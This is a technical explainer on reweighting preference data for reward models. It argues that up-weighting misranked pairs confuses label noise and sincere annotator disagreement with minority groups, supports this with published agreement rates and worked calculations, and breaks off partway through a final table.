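# Annotator disagreement mistaken for minority groups in error-based reweighting of preference data

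## Preference pairs, reward models and reweighting by error

A reward model is a neural network that gives numerical scores to a language model's responses. Developers train the reward model on human judgments, then use its scores to train the language model to produce responses people like, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The judgments come as preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. Annotators often label the same pair differently, so a reward model trained on everyone's labels will rank some pairs the opposite way from their labels.

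Error-based reweighting is one way to address those failures. The developer trains a model, finds the examples it got wrong, and trains again with extra weight on them, in the hope that the errors come largely from a minority that ordinary training neglects. But a good reward model also gets mislabeled pairs wrong, so they receive the extra weight too.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. For language models the items are responses and the strengths are reward scores. The probability that an annotator picks the chosen response over the rejected one is sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where the sigmoid function,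 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?" The short one recommends seven minutes and a rinse under cold water, and scores 0.5. The long one, which runs to four paragraphs, recommends twelve minutes and scores 2.0. If the annotator chose the long response, the model has ranked the pair correctly, and the difference is +1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the annotator chose the short response, the difference is −1.5, the probability is 0.18 and the loss is 1.70.

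Even before any reweighting, the misranked pair also has a larger effect on the model's update. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has a size of one minus the probability. This is 0.82 for the misranked pair, about four and a half times the 0.18 for the correctly ranked one.

The formula doesn't include who gave the label or why. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), which uses the same loss, simply describes preference data as noisy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that real labels depend not only on the quality of the responses but also on ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values. The label used to train the reward model records only which response won, not which of these factors influenced the choice.

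### Just Train Twice and its relatives

The simplest version of error-based reweighting comes from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. They designed it for image and text classifiers that lean on a shortcut. In Waterbirds, one of their four datasets, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the waterbirds in the training images have water behind them. A classifier can do well on average from the background alone, and it then fails on a waterbird in a forest. The algorithm (JTT for short) has four steps:

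1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but only briefly. A network that trains for long enough can memorize every label, which would leave no errors to collect.
2. Run that model over its own training data and collect every example it misclassifies. This collection is the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains each error-set example λ times and every other example once.
4. Train a final model on the new set.

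When the method is applied to preference data, the error set consists of the pairs where the first reward model scores the rejected response above the chosen one. The second round of training minimizes λ × (total loss on the error set) + (total loss on all other pairs), which is the same as ordinary training when λ is 1.

The weights in the original experiments were large. Liu and colleagues chose a λ of 6 for their two text datasets, 50 for a dataset of celebrity faces and 100 for Waterbirds. Their reported rates imply that the Waterbirds error set held between 5% and 6% of the training images. Copied a hundred times, those images make up roughly 85% of the final model's training data.

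The method raised worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on whichever group of examples the model handles worst, from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and by about 16 points on average across the four datasets, while average accuracy fell modestly. The gain is a little surprising because so few of the errors came from the worst group. Waterbirds on land, the worst group, made up only 19% of the Waterbirds error set, and in a dataset of sentence pairs the worst group made up 2%. Other neglected groups accounted for part of the rest. When the researchers swapped each Waterbirds error for a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy barely changed, to 86%, so the particular errors mattered little except as a rough indicator of group.

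Liu and colleagues also needed a small validation set, with a group label on every example, to choose λ and the length of the first round. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped to 62.5%. A developer who does not know which groups exist in the preference data cannot build such a validation set.

Two older methods favor high-loss examples in other ways. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trained two networks side by side, pushed the first toward easy examples, and weighted each example for the second by the first network's share of their combined loss. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average loss with the worst average that any reweighting of the data within a set limit could produce, and so puts the weight on the examples with the highest losses. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated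 Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) applied DRO to fairness.

These methods are several years old, and researchers now use them mostly as baselines. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with 24 others, including JTT, Learning from Failure and a variant of DRO. When settings were chosen without subgroup labels, JTT did substantially worse than ordinary training on a registry of heart patients.

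Preference training still uses softer forms of the underlying idea. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained reward models on about 40,000 human-labeled pairs with a "focal" Bradley-Terry loss. It multiplies each pair's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the label and γ sets the strength. With γ at 2, the multiplier on the egg pair is about twenty times larger when the model misranks it than when it ranks it correctly. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a milder variant, used for a released language model, that reduces the loss on pairs the reward model already ranks correctly, with larger reductions for easier pairs, and keeps misranked pairs at full weight. Both teams said they wanted training to concentrate on hard pairs, and neither cited minorities as a reason.

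Other methods do the opposite and give misranked pairs less weight. *FocalPO* (2025) modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the multiplier p^γ, which nearly removes pairs that the model misranks badly. The related method Dr.DPO has "distributionally robust" in its name but, according to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also raises the weight of pairs to whose labels the model already assigns high probability. Whether a misranked pair should get more or less weight depends on why the model misranked it.

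### Two meanings of "minority"

The word "minority" covers two different things in this literature, and much of the confusion about reweighting preference data comes from sliding between them.

Liu and colleagues treat a minority as a group of examples on which a shortcut fails. The counterpart in preference data is a cue-conflicting pair, one of the minority of pairs on which a common shortcut, such as "longer is better", gives the wrong answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that longer responses are chosen too often in preference datasets, so reward models learn length as a stand-in for quality. This stand-in fails when the shorter response is better. Such pairs still have a right answer, just as a photograph of a duck in a forest does. Careful annotators would agree on it, and the text of the two responses contains what the model needs to find it. Extra weight on these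 pairs encourages the model to rely on content over length, which is the kind of correction JTT was designed to make.

The other kind of minority is a group of annotators or users who share preferences that differ from the majority's. Hashimoto and colleagues were concerned with this kind. Their motivating case was a speech recognizer that fails speakers with minority accents, and they tested DRO on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. DRO raised the median satisfaction of users typing the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, with only a slight loss for the others.

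The two groups in that test typed different text, however, so one system could in principle serve both. With preference pairs, two people can read the same prompt and the same two responses and give opposite labels. A reward model that assigns each response a single score can satisfy only one of them, and no feature of the text would reconcile their labels. The effect of extra weight on such a pair depends on λ and on how many people chose each response, but any change that fits one label better fits the other worse.

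This is why research on minority groups usually starts with knowing who belongs to them. *PAFO* (2026) assumes that a reward model trained on everyone's data mostly learns the majority's preferences, and trains that model further on data from users already identified as a minority to get a second model for them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the broader point that pooled comparisons do not produce a neutral "human preference". The resulting score depends on whom the developers sampled and which loss function they used to combine the answers. Reweighting by error changes how the answers are combined, though no one has decided whose preferences should count for more.

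### Four reasons for the same error

In the boiled egg example, the reward model scores the long response 2.0 and the short one 0.5, the label records that the annotator chose the short one, and the loss is 1.70. At least four different histories could explain this loss.

The annotator may have preferred the long response but clicked the wrong button or mixed up which response was on the left. If asked again, they would probably choose the long one, as would most other people. This is label noise, a label that does not reflect the annotator's stable preference. Giving it extra weight teaches the model a preference that the annotator does not hold.

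The pair may be cue-conflicting. Suppose the last paragraph of the long response suggests reheating the egg in its shell in a microwave, which can make it burst. Anyone who reads that far picks the short response. The reward model scored the long response higher because of its length and missed the bad advice, so this pair should get extra weight.

Alternatively, both responses may be sound, and the annotator may prefer brief answers. This annotator would choose the short one again next month, as would a fair number of other people, though most prefer the fuller explanation. The label accurately records the annotator's taste even though it conflicts with the model's ranking, which correctly reflects the majority's. This is persistent disagreement, meaning that it recurs when the same people judge the same pair again.

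Finally, the prompt does not specify whether the egg should be soft-boiled, which takes seven minutes, or hard-boiled, which takes twelve. An annotator who pictured a soft-boiled egg chooses the short response, and one who pictured egg salad chooses the long one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists possible ambiguity, time pressure and cultural context among the conditions under which annotators work, and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree. Ambiguity falls between the other cases because nobody has made an error, but the label may not be stable, since the same person could read the question differently on another day. The better remedy is a clearer prompt, or a response that asks what kind of egg the user wants.

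One pair can have several of these causes, and annotators disagree often enough that a developer cannot dismiss the last two as rare. JTT would put the pair in the error set and multiply it by the same λ in all four cases.

### The mistaken inference

It is a mistake to conclude that a label represents an underserved minority of people because a first reward model got the pair wrong. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023), which introduces a successor to JTT, explains the reasoning behind this inference. Ordinary training fits the easy groups first, so researchers can treat the examples it misclassifies as "a proxy for hard-to-learn groups". This is reasonable on Waterbirds, where the bird's species determines the label. With preference data, it requires that few of the errors come from labeling mistakes, and that the rest reflect what a group of people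 wants rather than a shortcut the model has taken. Success on image benchmarks supports neither assumption.

Researchers recognized part of the danger early. Hashimoto and colleagues warned that high-loss groups created by an adversary "can easily resemble a minority group", and left open whether any algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) applied the criticism to JTT and one form of DRO, which upweight mislabeled points along with other high-loss points and lose accuracy when the data is noisy.

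The inference still appears in work on preferences, sometimes in papers that also argue against it. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) compares the labels of annotators in seven countries with the rankings of a "global" reward model trained on broad data. It says that the pairs on which the two disagree "represent genuinely distinctive cultural preferences". Later, the paper acknowledges that some of these labels may be annotator error and reasons that error is more likely when the disagreement is larger, so its method gives large disagreements less weight.

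For comparison, they also tried the reverse, giving each pair more weight the more strongly the global model disagreed with its label. The egg pair would get a weight of about 4.5. With the smaller of their two reward models, average accuracy on all of a country's held-out pairs fell from 62.1% under ordinary fine-tuning to 56.6%, while accuracy on the held-out pairs that the global model misranks rose from 27.4% to 46.7%. With the larger model, overall accuracy fell by only about one point. A model that had merely learned to reverse some of the global model's rankings would also improve on the misranked pairs, whether their labels came from taste or from mistakes, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model learned a minority's preferences.

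## How often annotators disagree, and why

When two people choose the better of the same two responses, they typically agree between 60% and 80% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. This leaves many dissenting labels for error-based reweighting to amplify. The figures come from samples that several people labeled. Developers often cannot see this disagreement in their own training data, because a second label costs as much as labeling a new pair, and many datasets have only one label per pair.

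### Agreement between two people

The oldest figures show the lowest agreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four texts, so random guesses would match only 25% of the time. One of the paper's authors and a hired labeler made the same pick 44% of the time when judging sentiment and 38% when judging summaries.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers instead compared two summaries of the same post and marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one was better. Two labelers agreed on 72% of the training comparisons they shared. On summaries from a single model, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other no more often, at 73%. The comparison with researchers ignored confidence and left out every pair on which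 either person was indifferent.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, measured how often hired labelers agreed with one another. Those who produced the training data had passed a screening test and agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group that had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. Labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt and could mark ties, but the passage that gives these rates does not explain how ties were counted.

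Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, with company researchers and crowdworkers agreeing on only about 63% of roughly 320 pairs. Ties don't explain the disagreement, since the dataset left out comparisons on which the crowdworker chose the weakest available preference. The researchers called this agreement poor, but they also suspected the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set. They had chosen crowdworkers for their writing quality and never filtered them by agreement.

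Agreement also depends on how the question is worded. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found 61.65% agreement when crowdworkers gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. An annotator who can give only one answer has to weigh safety against helpfulness, and not everyone weighs them the same way.

More recent studies fall in the same range. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following, used 16 annotators with university degrees who had each labeled at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Average agreement was still only 67.0%, ranging from 59.5% on one kind of instruction to 74.3% on another. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time. *TaP* (2025) reported close to 80% agreement between annotators on 300 samples.

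The way ties are counted can greatly change measured agreement. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gave two annotators half a point when only one of them called a tie, and reported agreement of 0.72. A stricter count would treat such a pair as a disagreement. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used the stricter count on MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), 26% of all MultiPref labels are ties. If the two experts called ties independently at that rate, exactly one of them would call a tie on about 39% of pairs, so ties could account for much of the 50.1%.

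Some published agreement figures are far higher because the researchers removed disagreement before measuring it. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five labels per pair, without a tie option. They measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weighting penalizes larger differences between answers more heavily. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. They then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

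Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) filtered in a similar way for *HelpSteer3-Preference* and reported agreement of 0.890 on more than 40,000 pairs. They reasoned that labels spread widely when the task is too subjective or when annotators miss something important. Their filter drops the pair in both cases, so it also removes the labels of any minority whose taste produced the spread.

### Contested pairs are more common than disagreements between two people

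Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Diverging Preferences*, later published at the machine-learning conference ICML. Earlier releases had contained only aggregated labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses, chose the better one or a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

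A pair counts as diverging if its annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

A reader could easily take "39% of pairs" to mean that two people disagree 39% of the time. The share of contested pairs is a different quantity, and it grows with the number of people asked. Suppose that all annotators share the same preference on every pair, and that label noise reverses each label independently with flip rate f. Two annotators differ when exactly one of their labels flips, which has probability 2f(1 − f). With n annotators, a pair escapes dissent only if no label flips or all of them do, so the share of contested pairs is

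1 − (1 − f)^n − f^n

With a flip rate of 15%, this gives:

| Annotators per pair | Pairs with at least one dissent | Chance that two given annotators differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 26% |
| 3 | 38% | 26% |
| 4 | 48% | 26% |
| 5 | 56% | 26% |

The annotators in the first and last rows are equally careful. A dataset with five labels per pair will appear to have more disagreement than one with two, even if the same people labeled both.

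The measured rate of disagreement in MultiPref depends on the definition of disagreement as much as on the number of annotators. Jha finds that the two experts differ on 50% of pairs, while Zhang and colleagues find that all four annotators diverge on only 39%. Adding annotators cannot reduce disagreement, and the second figure is lower because it leaves out slight disagreements and does not treat a tie as a vote against the winner. Jha also found that the two experts agreed with each other, and the two crowdworkers with each other, on only 27.6% of pairs, and that the experts' answer differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of those. All four annotators therefore gave the same answer on about 21% of pairs, so 79% are contested under another reasonable definition, which counts any difference in answers.

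Neither figure measures how much of the dissent is noise. In the model above, a flip rate of just under 12% would produce dissent on 39% of four-annotator pairs even if all annotators had the same tastes. Error-free labels would produce the same 39% if about 12% of people preferred the other response on every pair. The real definition differs slightly because of ties and slight preferences, but the count of contested pairs is still compatible with either explanation. Zhang and colleagues read the pairs to distinguish between them.

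### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers drew 100 diverging pairs at random from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement, in four classes. The percentages below show the share of diverging pairs each cause applied to. They add up to about 160% for each dataset because one pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | What the annotators differ over | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
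|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to include | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | How to treat a request that raises safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
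| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether to attempt a task or say it cannot be done | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer or decline | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other errors | How much a flaw in a response matters, or whether there is one | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses the considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. The HelpSteer2 prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is an example of underspecification. One response describes itself as a robust database server, and the other prints a command prompt. The frequencies of the refusal classes differ sharply between the datasets,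 partly because some MultiPref prompts come from a collection designed to provoke harmful answers.

The researchers conclude from this that factors such as complexity, verbosity and how annotators interpret an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements. They therefore attribute most disagreement to individual preference rather than annotator error.

The percentages come from small samples. With 100 pairs, an estimate of 38% has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. To check the list of causes, three of the authors, who had written it together, separately coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. They agreed only moderately on why annotators had disagreed. Their agreement on the exact set of causes, measured by kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A measure that gives partial credit for overlapping sets was 0.68 and 0.62.

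### Reward models score contested pairs decisively

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's scores can be used to identify pairs that annotators disagree on. They trained two sets of Bradley-Terry models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one on the majority label for each pair and the other on every annotator's label. They measured how strongly each model favored its preferred response on held-out pairs.

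The majority-label model for MultiPref gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.786 on agreed pairs, where nobody voted against the majority's choice, and 0.798 on diverging pairs. The average was 0.820 on pairs where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. For HelpSteer2, the averages were 0.751 on agreed pairs and 0.722 on diverging pairs. Training on every label lowered the MultiPref averages to similar levels, 0.669 on agreed pairs and 0.663 on diverging pairs. The majority-label model's scores partly reflected ties, averaging 0.663 where most MultiPref annotators called a tie.

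The researchers also tested whether a small score difference could detect contested pairs. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random contested pair above a random agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5. The majority-label models scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2. Reward models that predict the distribution of annotator opinion did better, scoring 0.615 on MultiPref and up to 0.648 on HelpSteer2, but they were still weak detectors.

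These results matter for reweighting because the loss on a label depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. When a model gives one response a probability of about 0.8 of being preferred, a label for the other response has a loss of about 1.6, close to the 1.70 for the misranked egg pair. A dissenter's label on a contested pair and an accidental label on a pair that everyone else agrees about would look much the same in the error set.

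### Whether the disagreement is preference

The taxonomy shows that people had something to disagree about. Whether they disagreed because of it is less certain.

The list has no category for annotators' own slips, such as mixing up left and right. Its "errors" class covers flaws in the responses, such as a wrong algorithm stated with confidence, which annotators may miss or forgive. An annotator's slip can't be seen in the responses, so someone who reads the pair afterward will attribute the disagreement to the most visible difference between them. A coder given the short and long answers about boiling an egg would write "verbosity" whether the dissenting annotator liked brevity or clicked the wrong button.

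The study also lacks a comparison group. The researchers coded only pairs on which annotators had disagreed, and they knew this while coding. Language model responses often differ in length and format, so many pairs on which annotators agreed presumably do too. If 38% of the agreed pairs also differed conspicuously in length, a 38% share among diverging pairs would be no evidence that length caused the disagreement. Researchers could test this with little extra work by coding a mixture of agreed and diverging pairs without knowing which were which.

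Other findings suggest that at least some disagreement does not come from firm differences in taste. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, but it reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor put every annotation through at least two human reviews. A conversation or review is more likely to change the judgment of someone who overlooked something than of someone with a firm preference. But colleagues also defer to one another, and reviewers can impose a house standard, so neither result gives a clean estimate of how much disagreement is error.

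However, when the summarization researchers excluded workers with poor agreement rates, their reward model did not improve, and most of their attempts to filter the data made it worse. Including even low-confidence labels worked better than omitting them. Dissenting labels therefore carried some information, although labels can be useful even if they are wrong fairly often.

A single answer may also fall somewhere between a preference and a mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers with no underlying preference at all. A person who has never thought about how long an answer about eggs should be will still choose one of the two responses. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied the latitude annotators have when principles conflict, as when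 an accurate medical answer would also frighten the patient. In two datasets of safety judgments, they found that annotators often used this latitude arbitrarily. An arbitrary choice between two defensible responses is not an error, but the same person might choose differently next week. Finding out requires asking that person to judge the same pair again, because agreement between different people doesn't show whether one person's choices are stable.

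People with a stable dissenting preference form a minority group, in the sense that matters for fairness, only if the same people side together across many comparisons. If the mix of dissenters changes from one comparison to the next, reweighting has no group to serve. *TASTE* (2026), a study of preferences in graphic design, shows how dissent can arise without factions. Five designers rated aesthetics, and the same designer was in the pair that disagreed most on each of the five qualities they judged. That designer lowered agreement on every quality, but the group did not split into camps.

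The best candidates for groups in MultiPref are its experts and its crowdworkers. Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, and found that the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite responses on 9.2% of them. Noise could produce nearly all of this apparent difference between the two groups. If all four people shared the same preferences and there were no ties, the experts would still oppose the crowdworkers on about 6% of such pairs with a 15% flip rate, and on about 9% with an 18% flip rate.

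Jha also had three language models judge the same pairs. All three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by between 3.7 and 6.9 percentage points. This result is harder to explain by equal noise, since the models should have agreed equally often with both pools if the pools were interchangeable. Either the pools have somewhat different preferences or the experts' labels are noisier, and one round of labels is not enough to tell which.

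Many datasets cannot be used to measure how often annotators disagree. Jha tried to include two more, PRISM and HelpSteer2, but had to leave both out. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. The standard release of HelpSteer2 contains averaged scores without a record of who gave them.

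## What one label per pair can reveal

Agreement rates are often the only evidence a developer has about label quality. Converting them into an error rate requires an assumption that the developer cannot test with the labels.

### From a disagreement rate to a flip rate

As in the earlier calculation of contested pairs, if all annotators share the same preference on every pair and slip independently with flip rate f, two of them disagree with probability D = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

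f = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

If two annotators disagree on 25% of pairs, the flip rate is about 15%, and if they disagree on 33%, it is about 21%. Agreement in published studies ranges from roughly 60% to 80%, which corresponds to flip rates from 28% down to 11%.

These figures are minimums if pairs differ in difficulty. Suppose annotators always label half the pairs correctly and label the other half at random. They disagree on 25% of pairs overall, and the average flip rate is also 25%, not the 15% that this disagreement would imply if all pairs were equally hard. Disagreement also misses shared mistakes, such as when a fluent but false claim fools both annotators.

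The assumption that everyone has the same preference matters more. If no labels flip but 15% of people prefer the other response on every pair, two people disagree 25.5% of the time, the same as if everyone shared a preference and 15% of labels flipped. A mixture of dissent and flips can also give this rate. If a share s of people dissent and labels flip at rate f, the share of labels that go against the majority's preference is s + f − 2sf. With 6.25% dissenters and a 10% flip rate, this share is also 15%.

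Methods for combining labels often decide by assumption whether disagreement comes from error or from different preferences. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) assumes that each comparison has one true preference, which each annotator reverses at their own rate, and treats a high rate as a sign of a poor annotator. Under that model, an annotator who consistently preferred brief answers would look careless if the others didn't share that preference.

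### What the error set contains

When 15% of all labels are flipped, the proportion of wrong labels in the error set is much higher than 15%.

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 preference pairs, a share m = 5% are cue-conflicting. The first reward model always follows the cue, for example by preferring the longer response. Label noise flips 15% of the labels, whether or not the pair is cue-conflicting.

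| Kind of pair | Label | Number of pairs | In the error set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Correct | 8,075 | No |
| Ordinary | Flipped | 1,425 | Yes |
| Cue-conflicting | Correct | 425 | Yes |
| Cue-conflicting | Flipped | 75 | No |

The developer wants the 425 correctly labeled cue-conflicting pairs and gets 1,425 mislabeled ones with them. The useful share of the error set is

m(1 − f) / [m(1 − f) + (1 − m)f]

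which is 23% here. With m still at 5%, the share falls quickly as the flip rate rises:

| Flip rate | Useful share of the error set |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 15% | 23% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 25% | 14% |

The useful pairs outnumber the mislabeled ones only when the flip rate is below m. Finding rare shortcut failures therefore requires very clean labels. If the minority makes up 5% of pairs, the flip rate must be below 5%, but ordinary agreement figures imply rates several times higher.

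As the first model gets more accurate, the useful share of its error set shrinks. If the model has learned to rank half of the cue-conflicting pairs correctly, that share drops from 23% to 13% at a 15% flip rate, because the learned pairs leave the error set while nearly all the mislabeled ones stay. If the model ranked every pair correctly, the error set would contain only label noise. This is a reason to stop the first round of training early, as JTT does, but stopping early removes none of the mislabeled pairs.

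JTT can work even when only a small share of the error set is useful, as it did on Waterbirds, where few of the errors came from the worst group. The labels there matched the bird's species, so extra copies of the other images taught the model little that was false. In the preference example, the labels in the other 77% of the error set favor the wrong response.

The effect depends on λ, the weight on the error set. With λ at 6, the lowest value in the JTT experiments, the flipped labels on ordinary pairs count as 8,550 examples and the correct ones as 8,075. A model that fits these weights will rank ordinary pairs backward. On the cue-conflicting pairs, the correct labels count as 2,550 examples and the incorrect ones as 75, so the reweighting works there. But a model that learned only "shorter is better" would fit both groups.

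Without label noise, λ would have to exceed 19 before the reweighted data favored the shorter response overall. With a 15% flip rate, it would only have to exceed 4.4. A developer who set λ to 19 to balance the two kinds of pairs would then put 81% of the total weight on labels that contradict the cue.

Real first models follow a cue less strictly, and real slips are probably more common on hard pairs, so these numbers illustrate a simple case and are not a forecast. The next section covers experiments with known label errors, which measure how far worst-group accuracy falls.

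### What extra weight does to a contested pair

The same arithmetic applies when the dissenting labels are sincere. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss amounts to matching the share of labels that favor each response in each pair as closely as the scores allow. If scores exist that reproduce all those shares, training with unlimited data recovers the shares exactly.

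Suppose a share p of labels favor response A over response B, and the first model ranks A higher. The labels for B are then in the error set and get weight λ. If q is the probability that the final model gives to A, its loss on the pair is proportional to

−p log q − λ(1 − p) log(1 − q)

Setting the slope to zero gives p/q = λ(1 − p)/(1 − q), and therefore

q = p / [p + λ(1 − p)]

For a pair whose labels split 70 to 30 in favor of A, ordinary training gives q = 0.70. With λ at 5, q falls to 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or 0.32, so the final model ranks B first.

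The ranking reverses whenever the majority's share is below λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 5, this threshold is 83%. For λ = 50 and λ = 100, which Liu and colleagues used on images, it is 98% and 99%. On preference data, weights that large would reverse nearly every pair with noticeable dissent. When the dataset has one label per pair, p refers to a set of pairs that the model treats alike, since a single label cannot show disagreement. The formula would not apply to a model flexible enough to memorize each label, but such a model would not have learned anything that carries over to new pairs.

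The formula doesn't depend on why 30% of the labels favored B. If everyone prefers the long answer about boiling an egg and 30% of the labels are mistakes, the final model is wrong for everyone. If 30% of people firmly prefer the short answer, the final model now serves them but fails the other 70%. A further round, starting from the reversed model, would put the majority's labels in the error set and reverse the ranking again.

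A reasonable argument for siding with the 30% is that they may care more. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example in which 70% of users slightly prefer an option and the other 30% strongly oppose it. Suppose the option is worth 1 unit to each member of the majority and −10 to each member of the minority, so that it makes users worse off by 2.3 units on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the majority choose it 73% of the time and the minority almost never do, so it wins about 51% of comparisons. Ordinary training therefore ranks it first despite the average harm.

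Extra weight on the dissenting labels would correct this case, but it would have the same effect on the model if those labels were mistakes or if the minority were indifferent. Aouad and colleagues also prove that when people's preferences vary symmetrically around the average, the response that wins most comparisons is the one with the higher average value. In such a population, reversing a majority always moves the model away from what people want on average.

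A developer would need to know how strongly people feel, which single choices don't show. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can learn the average reward across different types of users from anonymous preferences. With a little information about the annotators, such as a second label from the same user for each label, a modified version of DPO can make an approximate correction.

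### What anonymous choices leave open

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out exactly how much a set of anonymous labels leaves undetermined. In their model, an annotator facing a pair may prefer one response, prefer the other, or have no answer, which covers ties, refusals and responses the annotator can't compare. A forced-choice interface makes annotators without an answer choose anyway, and in the model they pick either response with equal probability.

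Count a choice of the long response as +1, a choice of the short one as −1 and no answer as 0. Each person has an average answer, the one they would give over many independent repetitions. Three quantities then describe a pair:

- μ, the average preference, is the mean of these personal averages across the population.
- τ, the persistent variance, is the variance of the personal averages. It measures how much people differ from one another after each person's own inconsistency has averaged out.
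- α is the share of answers that are really non-answers.

By the theorem, anonymous forced choices determine only μ. The same data fit any α up to 1 − |μ| and, for a given α, any τ up to 1 − α − μ². For a pair that splits 70 to 30, μ is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so non-answers (α) could make up 0 to 60% of responses, and the persistent variance (τ) could be anywhere from 0 to 0.84.

Four populations that produce this split show how different the possibilities are:

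| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with themselves | Gap | Would abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers long; 30% of labels flip | 42% | 42% | 0 points | 0% |
| 70% always choose long, 30% always choose short | 42% | 0% | 42 points | 0% |
| 79% prefer long, 21% prefer short; 15% of labels flip | 42% | 25.5% | 16.5 points | 0% |
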